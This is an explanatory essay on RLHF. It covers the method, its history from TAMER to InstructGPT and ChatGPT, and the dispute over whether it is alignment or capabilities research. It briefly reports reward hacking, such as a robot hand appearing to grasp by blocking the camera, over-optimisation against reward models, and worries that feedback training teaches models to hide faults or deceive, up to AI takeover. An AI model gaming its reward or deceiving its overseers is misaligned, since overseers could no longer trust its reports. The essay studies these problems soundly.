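# RLHF: from alignment success to capabilities research

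## What RLHF is, and what "alignment" and "capabilities" research mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare the model's outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which output they would prefer, and developers then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF by these three processes and describes two uses for it, as a basic technique for studying AI alignment and as a practical method for making deployed systems behave well.

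The researchers best known for developing RLHF presented it as alignment research, work that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people, some of them alignment researchers, began to describe it as capabilities research, saying it had made AI commercially viable and sped up the race to build it. Which description fits depends partly on what RLHF does to a model and partly on what the two labels mean.

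### How RLHF works

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. A base model can reproduce many facts but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1 with RLHF and other methods, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

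The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step gives RLHF a sensible starting point but doesn't yet involve a reward.

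Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Rankings have a practical advantage over numerical scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people had trouble scoring consistently, and in artificial tests that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The judgements are still noisy, since two InstructGPT contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time.

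The researchers then fitted a reward model to the comparisons. They took a fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. To connect these numbers with people's choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

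$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one the person rejected:

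$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

Suppose contractors compare two answers to the same question and three in four prefer A. The odds for A are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the reward model fits these judgements best when it scores A 1.10 points above B. Before training, it might score the two equally, which predicts a probability of one half and gives a loss of 0.69 on every comparison. With a gap of 1.10, the loss is 0.29 for each person who chose A and 1.39 for each who chose B. The average is 0.56, and any wider or narrower gap gives a higher one. Because only the gap matters, scores of 1.10 and 0 make the same prediction as scores of 6.10 and 5. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors'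 own example answers averaged zero.

In the last stage the reward model stands in for the contractors. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score: the model produces an answer, the answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. It takes far more trials than people could judge by hand. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the fine-tuned model it started from, the goal is

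$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. In practice the developers subtract $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ from each answer's score, so an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about $2.3\beta$ points.

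*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores mean little elsewhere. The toy example shows how much depends on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model can give only answers A and B, with equal probability. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model's odds of giving A are 3 to 1, the same as the split among the contractors. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1, so the model almost always gives A even though a quarter of the contractors preferred B.

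RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some standard language tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by adding one more term to the training objective, a bonus for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

RLHF optimises a prediction of what people approve of, which can differ from what the developers wanted. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise articles, it learned to copy whole sentences, and the contractors liked the results. The researchers suspected that some contractors used copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the model was fitted to that shortcut as well as to their judgement.

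### How RLHF differs from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both use human labour to change a base model's behaviour, and much of the later dispute is about how much RLHF adds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a human-written answer token by token. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this training objective doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate every example, including bad ones. RLHF scores the answer as a whole, and the rejected answers provide information about what to avoid.

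Imitation also requires someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues were interested in tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. In their best-known example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, in which people chose between video clips one or two seconds long. Nobody had to work out how to move the robot's joints or write a formula for a good backflip.

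For language models the gap is harder to judge, because people can write good answers. If imitating well-written conversations would have produced much the same chatbot, RLHF deserves little credit or blame for ChatGPT. Lambert, who has built RLHF systems since shortly after ChatGPT's release, thinks imitation would not have done so. He says that RLHF generalises far better across subjects than fine-tuning on instructions, and that the many attempts in 2023 to rely on small sets of example answers did poorly on harder tasks. He also acknowledges that RLHF requires far more data, computing and time.

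*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that trains the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In its experiments, the method matched or beat RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue. So the claim that RLHF was decisive could mean that the human comparisons were decisive or that the reinforcement learning was, and evidence for one need not support the other.

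### What the two labels mean

The narrowest common definition of alignment comes from Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called a system aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". Under the definition in his earlier post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them is still aligned, because it is trying to do what its owner wants. Making the assistant less prone to such mistakes is mostly a separate problem from aligning it.

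Ouyang and colleagues used a wider definition, in which an aligned language model acts in accordance with the user's intentions, including unstated ones such as not wanting falsehoods. They broke this down into being helpful, honest and harmless. Their main measure was how often the contractors preferred a model's answers. This is a reasonable measure, but a model can be preferred because it writes better or knows more, so a gain in ability can show up as a gain in alignment. They also acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they did not equate these preferences with human values at large.

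Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Clear examples are faster chips, better network designs and more efficient training algorithms. Many people use the phrase more loosely for anything that makes AI more useful or profitable, which includes most alignment research, because customers want products that do as they ask. The wide definition of alignment can likewise include capabilities research. The owner of a chess program intends it to win, so making it play better also makes it better aligned. RLHF counts as both under the wide definitions, and much of the dispute over it is between people who define the terms differently.

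Even under the narrow definitions, it is debatable whether RLHF improves capabilities. Lambert holds that training after the base-model stage mostly draws out abilities the model already has. He cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little except this later training, of which RLHF is only a part. One could argue that the model gained no new ability, or that the 13-point rise is a clear capability gain, since an ability is useless to users if nobody can access it.

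### Why people wanted differential progress

People who feared advanced AI used these labels to decide which work was worth doing. If a powerful system's goals conflict with humanity's, it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, so reliable methods of control need to arrive before the dangerous systems do. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI and is now a critic of the alignment community's plan, sums it up in *What just happened?* (2026) as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities". The general term for advancing safety more than capabilities is differential progress.

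Suppose that dangerous AI is twelve years away and that a reliable way of controlling it would take ten years to develop, which leaves two years to spare. A discovery that brings control one year closer and dangerous AI two years closer is real progress on control, but it reduces the margin to one year. AI safety researchers call the unwanted effect on dangerous AI a capabilities externality. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, kept its research private by default because of this concern.

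The difference in size between the two fields added to the worry. The essay *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* puts the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300, compared with at least 100,000 people in machine learning. It puts OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about 7 people in a company of about 400. With so few safety researchers, one more could matter a great deal. But if a safety result also improved products, a far larger group would immediately have access to it and strong reasons to use it.

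Differential progress is hard to use as a standard because nobody can measure how much a project advances either alignment or capabilities. Both depend on what would have happened without the work, and Ngo argues that people can therefore justify almost any project by picking a convenient alternative history. His earlier essay, *Defining alignment research*, tried to define the field by the kind of work involved: studying rare, worst-case misbehaviour, and seeking a scientific understanding of neural networks rather than doing engineering. RLHF raises an average score and doesn't examine the network's inner workings, so it would do poorly by both criteria, whatever its effects on the pace of AI.

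### How the label changed

The method itself changed less than its reputation did. The main dates are these:

- June 2017: Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, train agents in Atari games and simulated robots from human comparisons. They mention both the danger of misaligned objectives and the wider reach that the method could give machine learning.
- September 2019: Ziegler and colleagues apply the method to a language model, GPT-2.
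- September 2020: Stiennon and colleagues use it to train models that summarise, and give long-term misalignment as part of their motive.
- March 2022: Ouyang and colleagues, of OpenAI's alignment team, publish InstructGPT.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT and announces that it used RLHF, with the same methods as for InstructGPT.
- Since then: alignment researchers, historians and the inventors themselves have argued over what RLHF was. By August 2026 Ngo was treating it as a leading example of how the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning.

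Several kinds of evidence help explain the change. Papers and company statements from before November 2022 show how people described the work before anyone knew how it would turn out. Experiments that train the same base model in different ways can isolate what RLHF changes in it, and the record of deployed products can show whether companies and customers valued those changes. The inventors have explained their reasons, though partly in reply to critics. Estimates of how fast AI would have moved without RLHF bear most directly on the charge that it did harm, but they are the least secure because no one can observe what would have happened. Later histories combine all of this evidence with the historians' own judgement, which risks hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once it has happened. Even a complete record would not settle the conceptual question of whether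 research should be classified by its results.

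## How RLHF was described before ChatGPT: papers, posts and company statements

### Human feedback outside AI safety

Training machines on people's judgements predates its use in safety research. In 2008 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, published *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In their method, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent builds a model of those signals and takes whichever action it predicts the person will like best. In Tetris, their agent was clearing more than 50 lines a game by its third game, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs that had no trainer. Knox and Stone presented the method as a practical way for people to pass on what they know to a machine quickly, without understanding how it learns.

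A few years later other researchers replaced ratings with comparisons and called the result preference-based reinforcement learning. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had an agent demonstrate behaviours and an expert rank them. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) used a medical example to explain why comparisons might be better than scores. Earlier researchers simulating cancer treatment had needed to combine tumour size, side effects and death into one number, so they set the patient's death at −60. No medical fact favours −60 over −600, but a doctor can usually tell which of two outcomes is worse. Safety researchers later made a similar argument, that important goals are hard to write down as formulas.

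Christiano and colleagues wrote in their 2017 paper that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group, and that their key contribution was "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". The earlier systems had worked on small problems, often with features that researchers had picked by hand.

Researchers outside the safety field also applied learning from human feedback to language. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward model to human ratings of about 2,500 summaries and used reinforcement learning to train a summariser against it. They specialised in language processing and wanted a better measure of quality than the standard one, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Their paper appeared in the same month as Ziegler and colleagues' paper applying RLHF to GPT-2. Safety researchers can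 therefore claim to have scaled the method up and pursued it persistently, but the basic idea was available to anyone who read the literature.

### The safety case up to 2017

In *Approval-directed agents*, a 2014 post, Christiano imagined a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate rather than pursuing a goal of its own. This is close to what the Tetris agent did, but Christiano's reason for it was safety. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, while Arthur would resist only if Hugh would approve of that.

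Hugh's time is limited, so in *Efficient feedback* (2015) Christiano discussed how a system could learn from few human judgements, for example by asking only about the most informative cases. He published these posts under the heading "AI control", his term at the time for what he later called alignment. In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016) he argued that people might build very powerful AI with existing techniques, and that researchers should therefore try to align systems of that kind. Researchers who accepted this argument would work with the same neural networks and training algorithms as other machine learning researchers.

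Christiano also wanted aligned systems to be as effective as unaligned ones. In 2018 he said that competitive pressure was "in some sense, the only reason there's a problem", because anyone who developed AI slowly would fall behind those who went fast. Developers could either agree to accept less effective systems or find alignment methods that didn't make systems less effective. Methods of the second kind have to produce AI that people want to use. On this view, the usefulness of RLHF was part of the safety plan from early on, so evidence that RLHF was useful can't by itself show that its developers had some other purpose.

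*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote with researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, made the subject more familiar to mainstream machine learning. It is about accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". In its running example, the owner of a cleaning robot could judge the robot's work properly by inspecting every room for an hour, but nobody will do this after each cleaning. The robot therefore has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether it can see any dirt, and may learn to hide the dirt. The paper calls the general problem scalable oversight. One of its proposals was to let an agent see its true reward in only a small fraction of cases and require it to do well in all of them. Amodei and his colleagues expected progress on this to help with safety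 and also to be useful for reinforcement learning in general.

A year later, Christiano and colleagues also appealed to both safety and usefulness. They cited recent concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems" and hoped that powerful systems could work "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". They also wrote that a way to learn goals that are hard to specify "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

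The experiments mostly tested how much human feedback the agents needed. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for the agents to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. The backflip, for which no true reward existed, took 900. Seven Atari games took about 5,500 comparisons each, and in most of them the agents learned a good deal but fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In the racing game Enduro they did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent driving at random almost never overtakes another car, so it gets no points to learn from, but the human judges gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead. In that game, human feedback improved performance on a task whose goal people already knew how to specify.

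OpenAI led its announcement of the paper with safety. It called removing the need for people to write goal functions "one step towards building safe AI systems", since a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. It also reported a failure in which a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the human judges as if it was grasping. Critics were still using this example in 2022.

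### From summaries to a product

Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that learning rewards for language was "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". They treated practicality and safety as parts of one aim. OpenAI's announcement emphasized safety more, describing the motive as moving "safety techniques closer to the general task of 'machines talking to humans'".

The paper describes an accident that supports the safety framing better than its stated motives do. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The same error reversed the penalty for drifting away from normal text, so instead of producing gibberish, the model stayed fluent while optimising for the opposite of what people wanted. The researchers had told their contractors to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write only that. The training ran overnight while the researchers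 were asleep, and they found the problem after it had finished. Nobody was harmed, but this was a small, real case of a capable system optimising the wrong objective, and it would have been hard to discover without building the system.

Stiennon and colleagues also claimed benefits for both capabilities and alignment in their 2020 paper. They began by arguing that language models had become good enough that the data and metrics used to train them were holding them back. Later in the paper, they wrote that their methods were "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". A summariser that makes up facts does little damage and is easy to catch, but they expected the mistakes of stronger systems to be subtler and to matter more. They also noted that the techniques would work for any task where people can judge the output.

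Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, went further in merging alignment with usefulness. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an aligned assistant as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", a standard that Ouyang and colleagues then adopted. Because helpfulness is part of the definition, a more useful assistant is to that extent more aligned. The paper did not yet use reinforcement learning. It found that modelling ranked human preferences worked much better than imitation, and reported that simple alignment methods "do not compromise the performance of large models". The "laboratory" in the title is the general assistant, a convenient place to test alignment ideas on a system with broad abilities.

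Four months later Anthropic published its own RLHF system in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Small models did worse on standard tests after the training, but larger ones improved on some of them, and the paper called these improvements "alignment bonuses". A safety-minded company was reporting a capabilities externality as good news, which is striking in view of what came later. Anthropic reasoned, as Christiano had in 2018, that developers would more readily adopt a safety method that didn't make their models less capable.

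OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, weeks before the paper came out. The company said the models were better than GPT-3 at following users' intentions, more truthful and less toxic, and that it had made them "using techniques developed through our alignment research". The new models were already the default on its paid service for programmers, which OpenAI described as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. It also suggested that the process could be thought of as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but users found hard to bring out by careful prompting.

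Ten months before ChatGPT, this announcement claimed gains in both safety and usefulness and openly treated a commercial release as a success for alignment. Ouyang and colleagues also made an economic argument in the paper. RLHF had used less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3, and they concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at that point a better investment than training larger models. They meant this to encourage alignment work, though a product manager with no interest in alignment could draw the same conclusion.

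*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note by an outside reader on a website for MIT Media Lab alumni, called the InstructGPT paper fantastic work when it was new and predicted that it would be a big deal. "Beyond the obvious alignment angle," the note continues, "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", because contractors had rated a small InstructGPT model as highly as a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The writer evidently took the paper's relevance to alignment for granted and saw no conflict between alignment and capabilities.

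### RLHF as a stepping stone

Most of the people who developed RLHF for safety reasons didn't think it would be enough. It depends on people recognising good behaviour, and these researchers expected AI systems eventually to do things that no unaided person could judge. They argued that RLHF was still worth working on because the more ambitious methods were built on top of it.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, written at DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. Where evaluation is itself hard, they propose training other AI systems to help with it, which they call recursive reward modelling. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for each round of feedback would take far too long, so the user relies on assistants that summarise the plot, check the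 grammar and assess character development. Each assistant has a narrower job that is easier to judge, and the user trains it with ordinary human feedback or with the help of still simpler assistants.

Iterated amplification is Christiano's version. A person $H$ first trains a weak assistant $A_0$. In every later round the person judges with the help of several copies of the latest assistant, and this team trains the next one:

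$$A_{n+1} = \text{Train}\big(\text{judgements of } H \text{ helped by copies of } A_n\big).$$

To evaluate a plan for a new hospital, the person might ask one copy to check the budget, another to estimate the number of patients and a third to look for legal problems. Christiano hoped the team would always be a better judge than the assistant it was training, however capable the assistants became. Whether errors stay small is an open question. Suppose a verdict is right only if ten such answers are all right, and each answer is wrong 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, almost 10% of the verdicts will be wrong, and the next assistant will learn from those wrong verdicts.

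*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who won. The hope is that a false claim is easier to spot when a capable opponent has an incentive to point out its flaw. The paper supported this with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single argument, and problems in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a larger class, by watching an ideal debate. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them, each trying to prove a different answer.

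Each of these schemes ends with somebody making a judgement and a model learning from it. Without the assistants in recursive reward modelling or amplification, or the opponent in debate, each would be very similar to plain RLHF. It therefore made sense to get plain RLHF working first, to provide both the components for the harder methods and a baseline to compare them with.

The argument also fitted how much time its advocates thought they had. In December 2021 Christiano told Filan, the host of AXRP, that AI had a 5 to 10% chance of doing most human work much faster than people within ten years, about 25% within twenty and about 50% within forty. Someone with that forecast could reasonably spend several years on foundational work. He also said that a failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20% worse in expectation, so he was hardly using the problem as a pretext.

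The next steps followed to some extent. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarise passages and then its own summaries, so that contractors could judge each step without reading the book. About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. These results are modest, but OpenAI's alignment team published both papers before ChatGPT existed, as we would expect if the researchers believed their own argument.

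OpenAI set out its official policy in *Our approach to alignment research* in August 2022. It called RLHF its main technique for aligning deployed models and "a core building block for the scalable alignment proposals that we're most excited about", but said that it didn't expect RLHF "to be sufficient to align AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever people can). The plan ended with AI systems doing alignment research themselves. One risk it listed was that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if nobody had aligned them, in which case this last step would fail.

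Some of the clearest statements that RLHF was inadequate came from people who supported the work. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to a July 2022 essay on AI takeover, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed a scenario in which developers simply trained ever more powerful agents with human feedback and automated rewards. "I expect an AI takeover eventually", Cotra wrote, even if the developers tested for bad behaviour and trained it away. When a reader asked why safety-minded people then worked on human feedback at all, Cotra replied that it was better than purely automated rewards such as winning games, that methods like debate needed it as a foundation, and that it provided a realistic baseline for testing them. But she also thought safety researchers should no longer spend much time refining plain RLHF.

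### Praise and dissent before ChatGPT

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the field's most pessimistic writers, rarely praised work from the large laboratories. But in September 2020 he called the summarisation paper "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems", referring to one experiment in particular. Stiennon and colleagues had trained a series of models to optimise the reward model's score more and more strongly, by letting them drift further from the starting point, and had asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Beyond a certain point, people liked them less and less while the reward model kept predicting improvement, until its predictions ran opposite to people's preferences.

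This is a measurement of an RLHF failure called over-optimisation, and Yudkowsky's approval of it isn't approval of RLHF as a way to make AI safe. His approval does show that a severe critic could count an RLHF paper as alignment research for its findings. A purely commercial team would have had some reason to run the same experiment, since it needs to know when to stop training, but less reason to publish a curve showing that the method eventually makes things worse.

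By the spring of 2022, people were already disputing RLHF's alignment label on LessWrong, a discussion site that many safety researchers use. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had written that RLHF was "actively harmful to avoiding AI doom". Sam Marks, who was then new to the subject, tried to reconstruct and answer the argument. As Marks understood it, Wentworth worried that human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the reviewer, so systems would learn to deceive and researchers would wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem. Marks replied that whether a model learns to deceive or to do the job is partly an empirical matter, which depends on how hard each is to learn and how good people are at checking. He also thought that RLHF could be one ingredient of a solution even if it failed alone.

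In the discussion that followed, one commenter made almost exactly the charge that became common after ChatGPT. The commenter suggested that big companies would adopt RLHF anyway, because their products would otherwise embarrass them. By developing and promoting it early, safety researchers would "help these companies get products to market sooner" and free up the companies' time for other capabilities research. On this reasoning, RLHF "should basically be thought of as capabilities research instead of alignment/safety research". The commenter was tentative, said they were new to the debate, and partly accepted the reply that, because of this early work, people would listen to safety researchers when the method ran into trouble.

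Christiano took part and agreed that "RLHF is being adopted more quickly than it otherwise would", which he counted as a success. In his view, companies had been deploying models that made no attempt to do what users wanted. They were moving to models that failed for narrower reasons, because human judges made mistakes or because a single error could do great harm, and researchers could study those problems. He thought there was a good chance that such "boring approaches" would work well enough to gain time. Both sides believed that safety researchers had sped up the adoption of RLHF, but they disagreed about whether that was good. The answer depends on whether failures in weak systems resemble the failures to expect in powerful ones. The sceptic doubted that they do, because a chatbot that hides a product's faults can learn to be more honest when people correct it, but a system that understood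 its situation and had aims of its own might only learn to hide those aims better.

Another participant denied that RLHF had produced any alignment, writing that InstructGPT was "not more aligned than GPT-3" and was simply better at many tasks. This commenter thought that most of the model's internal machinery still produced text like its training data, with a few habits added on top, and that companies now had a way to remove visible problems without fixing their causes. Christiano, who defined alignment by what a system is trying to do, replied that on many inputs GPT-3 was not trying to do what the user wanted and InstructGPT was, to the extent that it was trying to do anything. That qualification is a large concession, because if a model of that period had no real intentions, his definition doesn't clearly settle whether it was aligned, and the label depends on what one expects of later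 models.

On 25 August 2022, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* after the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had reviewed a draft. Hilton estimated that about 100 of the company's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. To counter the impression that OpenAI was neglecting alignment methods that could scale to AGI, he listed its recent alignment research, including InstructGPT, the book summaries and WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to answer questions by searching the web. Much of OpenAI's claim to be doing alignment research rested on RLHF and work derived from it.

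Wentworth replied in the comments that 30 was probably too high. He wrote that all the RLHF work was "basically capabilities work which makes alignment harder in the long term" and was only "billing itself" as alignment. He accused the researchers of paying lip service to the problem. He supposed that they had found prestigious, well-paid machine learning work with some nominal connection to alignment, then invented the justification.

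Wentworth's technical argument was that RLHF favours any behaviour that hides faults from the people giving feedback, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. A badly written reward formula tends to fail visibly, whereas a reward learned from human approval removes the failures people can see, and with them the warning that something is wrong. In response to the stepping-stone argument, he added that people are good at solving problems by building something, watching it go wrong and fixing it. If that approach is enough for AI, he argued, humanity will probably survive anyway, so the cases that matter are those where it fails because nobody can see what is wrong. One commenter doubted that Wentworth understood the people who value such gradual, experimental work. He responded by setting out their case, comparing AI with computer chips. Chipmakers reached tiny components by shrinking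 them a little at a time and solving the new problems at each size, most of which no one could have listed in advance.

Wentworth had said he would change his mind about the team's motives if he saw evidence that they had asked whether the work would reduce the chance of extinction, and would have dropped it if the answer had been no. Christiano replied that he had talked with the WebGPT researchers early on, when they were asking themselves whether the project's risks were significant. He believed they would probably not have gone ahead if anyone had given them convincing arguments that it was harmful. Wentworth accepted this, amended his comment and apologised. He still held that RLHF "makes alignment harder", both in choosing the right objective for a system (outer alignment) and in getting the system to adopt it (inner alignment).

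The label was therefore in dispute before ChatGPT, but almost only among a small circle of people who all took extinction from AI seriously. Papers and company statements consistently described RLHF as alignment research while advertising its usefulness. Critics in 2022 mostly objected that it would hide misalignment. In these exchanges, only one participant, a newcomer, raised the concern that it would speed up the industry, and nobody predicted a product on the scale of ChatGPT.

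## Experiments and benchmark studies: what RLHF changes in a model

Experiments can help distinguish between three possible effects of RLHF, though they can't settle the 2022 argument about whether InstructGPT was trying to do what users wanted. RLHF might give a model new abilities. It might only make existing abilities easier to use, so that a plain request gets what previously took a carefully written prompt. Or it might change the model's habits, such as whether it makes up a fact when it doesn't know one. The case for calling RLHF capabilities research is strongest if it adds abilities, and weaker but still serious if it only makes existing ones easier to use.

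The InstructGPT paper compared several ways of training the same base model. The comparison was more thorough than any in earlier work on general assistants, and both sides still cite its numbers as evidence.

### What people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues worked with GPT-3 models that had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The original training of the largest model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of that model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60. They used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three sizes, because this saved computing and training a larger one could be unstable.

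The main test used prompts from customers whose requests had been kept out of the training data. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, chosen as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range. Plain GPT-3 did worst. It did better with a few well-chosen examples placed before the request, better still after supervised fine-tuning, and best after RLHF. At the largest size, contractors preferred InstructGPT, the RLHF model, to the supervised model 73% of the time. In direct comparisons, they preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with the examples 71% of the time.

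The paper's best-known result is that contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. A later dispute depends on which version of GPT-3 this was. In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes OpenAI's statement of the result and adds in brackets that the larger model was "trained with supervised fine-tuning", citing the paper's first figure. He uses the result as evidence against Christiano's claim that supervised training on good dialogues would have done nearly as well as RLHF.

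Ngo's reading is wrong, though it is understandable because the figure plots how often each model beat the supervised one. In both the caption and the abstract, the model that lost to the small InstructGPT is "the 175B GPT-3". The researchers also report that the result holds even when GPT-3 gets the helpful examples, which they gave to the base model. So a small model with RLHF beat a huge model with no tuning, and a small supervised model might have beaten it too. The result is therefore little evidence of how RLHF compares with imitation.

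The 73% figure is the one that bears on Christiano's claim, because it shows how often people preferred RLHF to imitation when the models were the same size. It is good evidence that RLHF added something to this supervised model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts, but weaker evidence about what a company could have achieved by spending the whole budget on better examples to imitate.

Ngo mentions the AI researcher Beth Barnes's caution that the result probably reflects overfitting, because training targeted the preferences of the same contractors who then graded the models. He thinks this doesn't change his point much. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for overfitting. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups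 and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of people in the group left out 69.6%.

These checks make it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals. It may still have learned tastes that paid raters share, since the second group came from the same suppliers and worked for the same client. The results show one such taste, for humility. The instructions encouraged contractors to reward it, and the researchers suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. GPT-3 gave a worse answer, describing the pumpkin as a strong magnet.

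### What changed besides popularity

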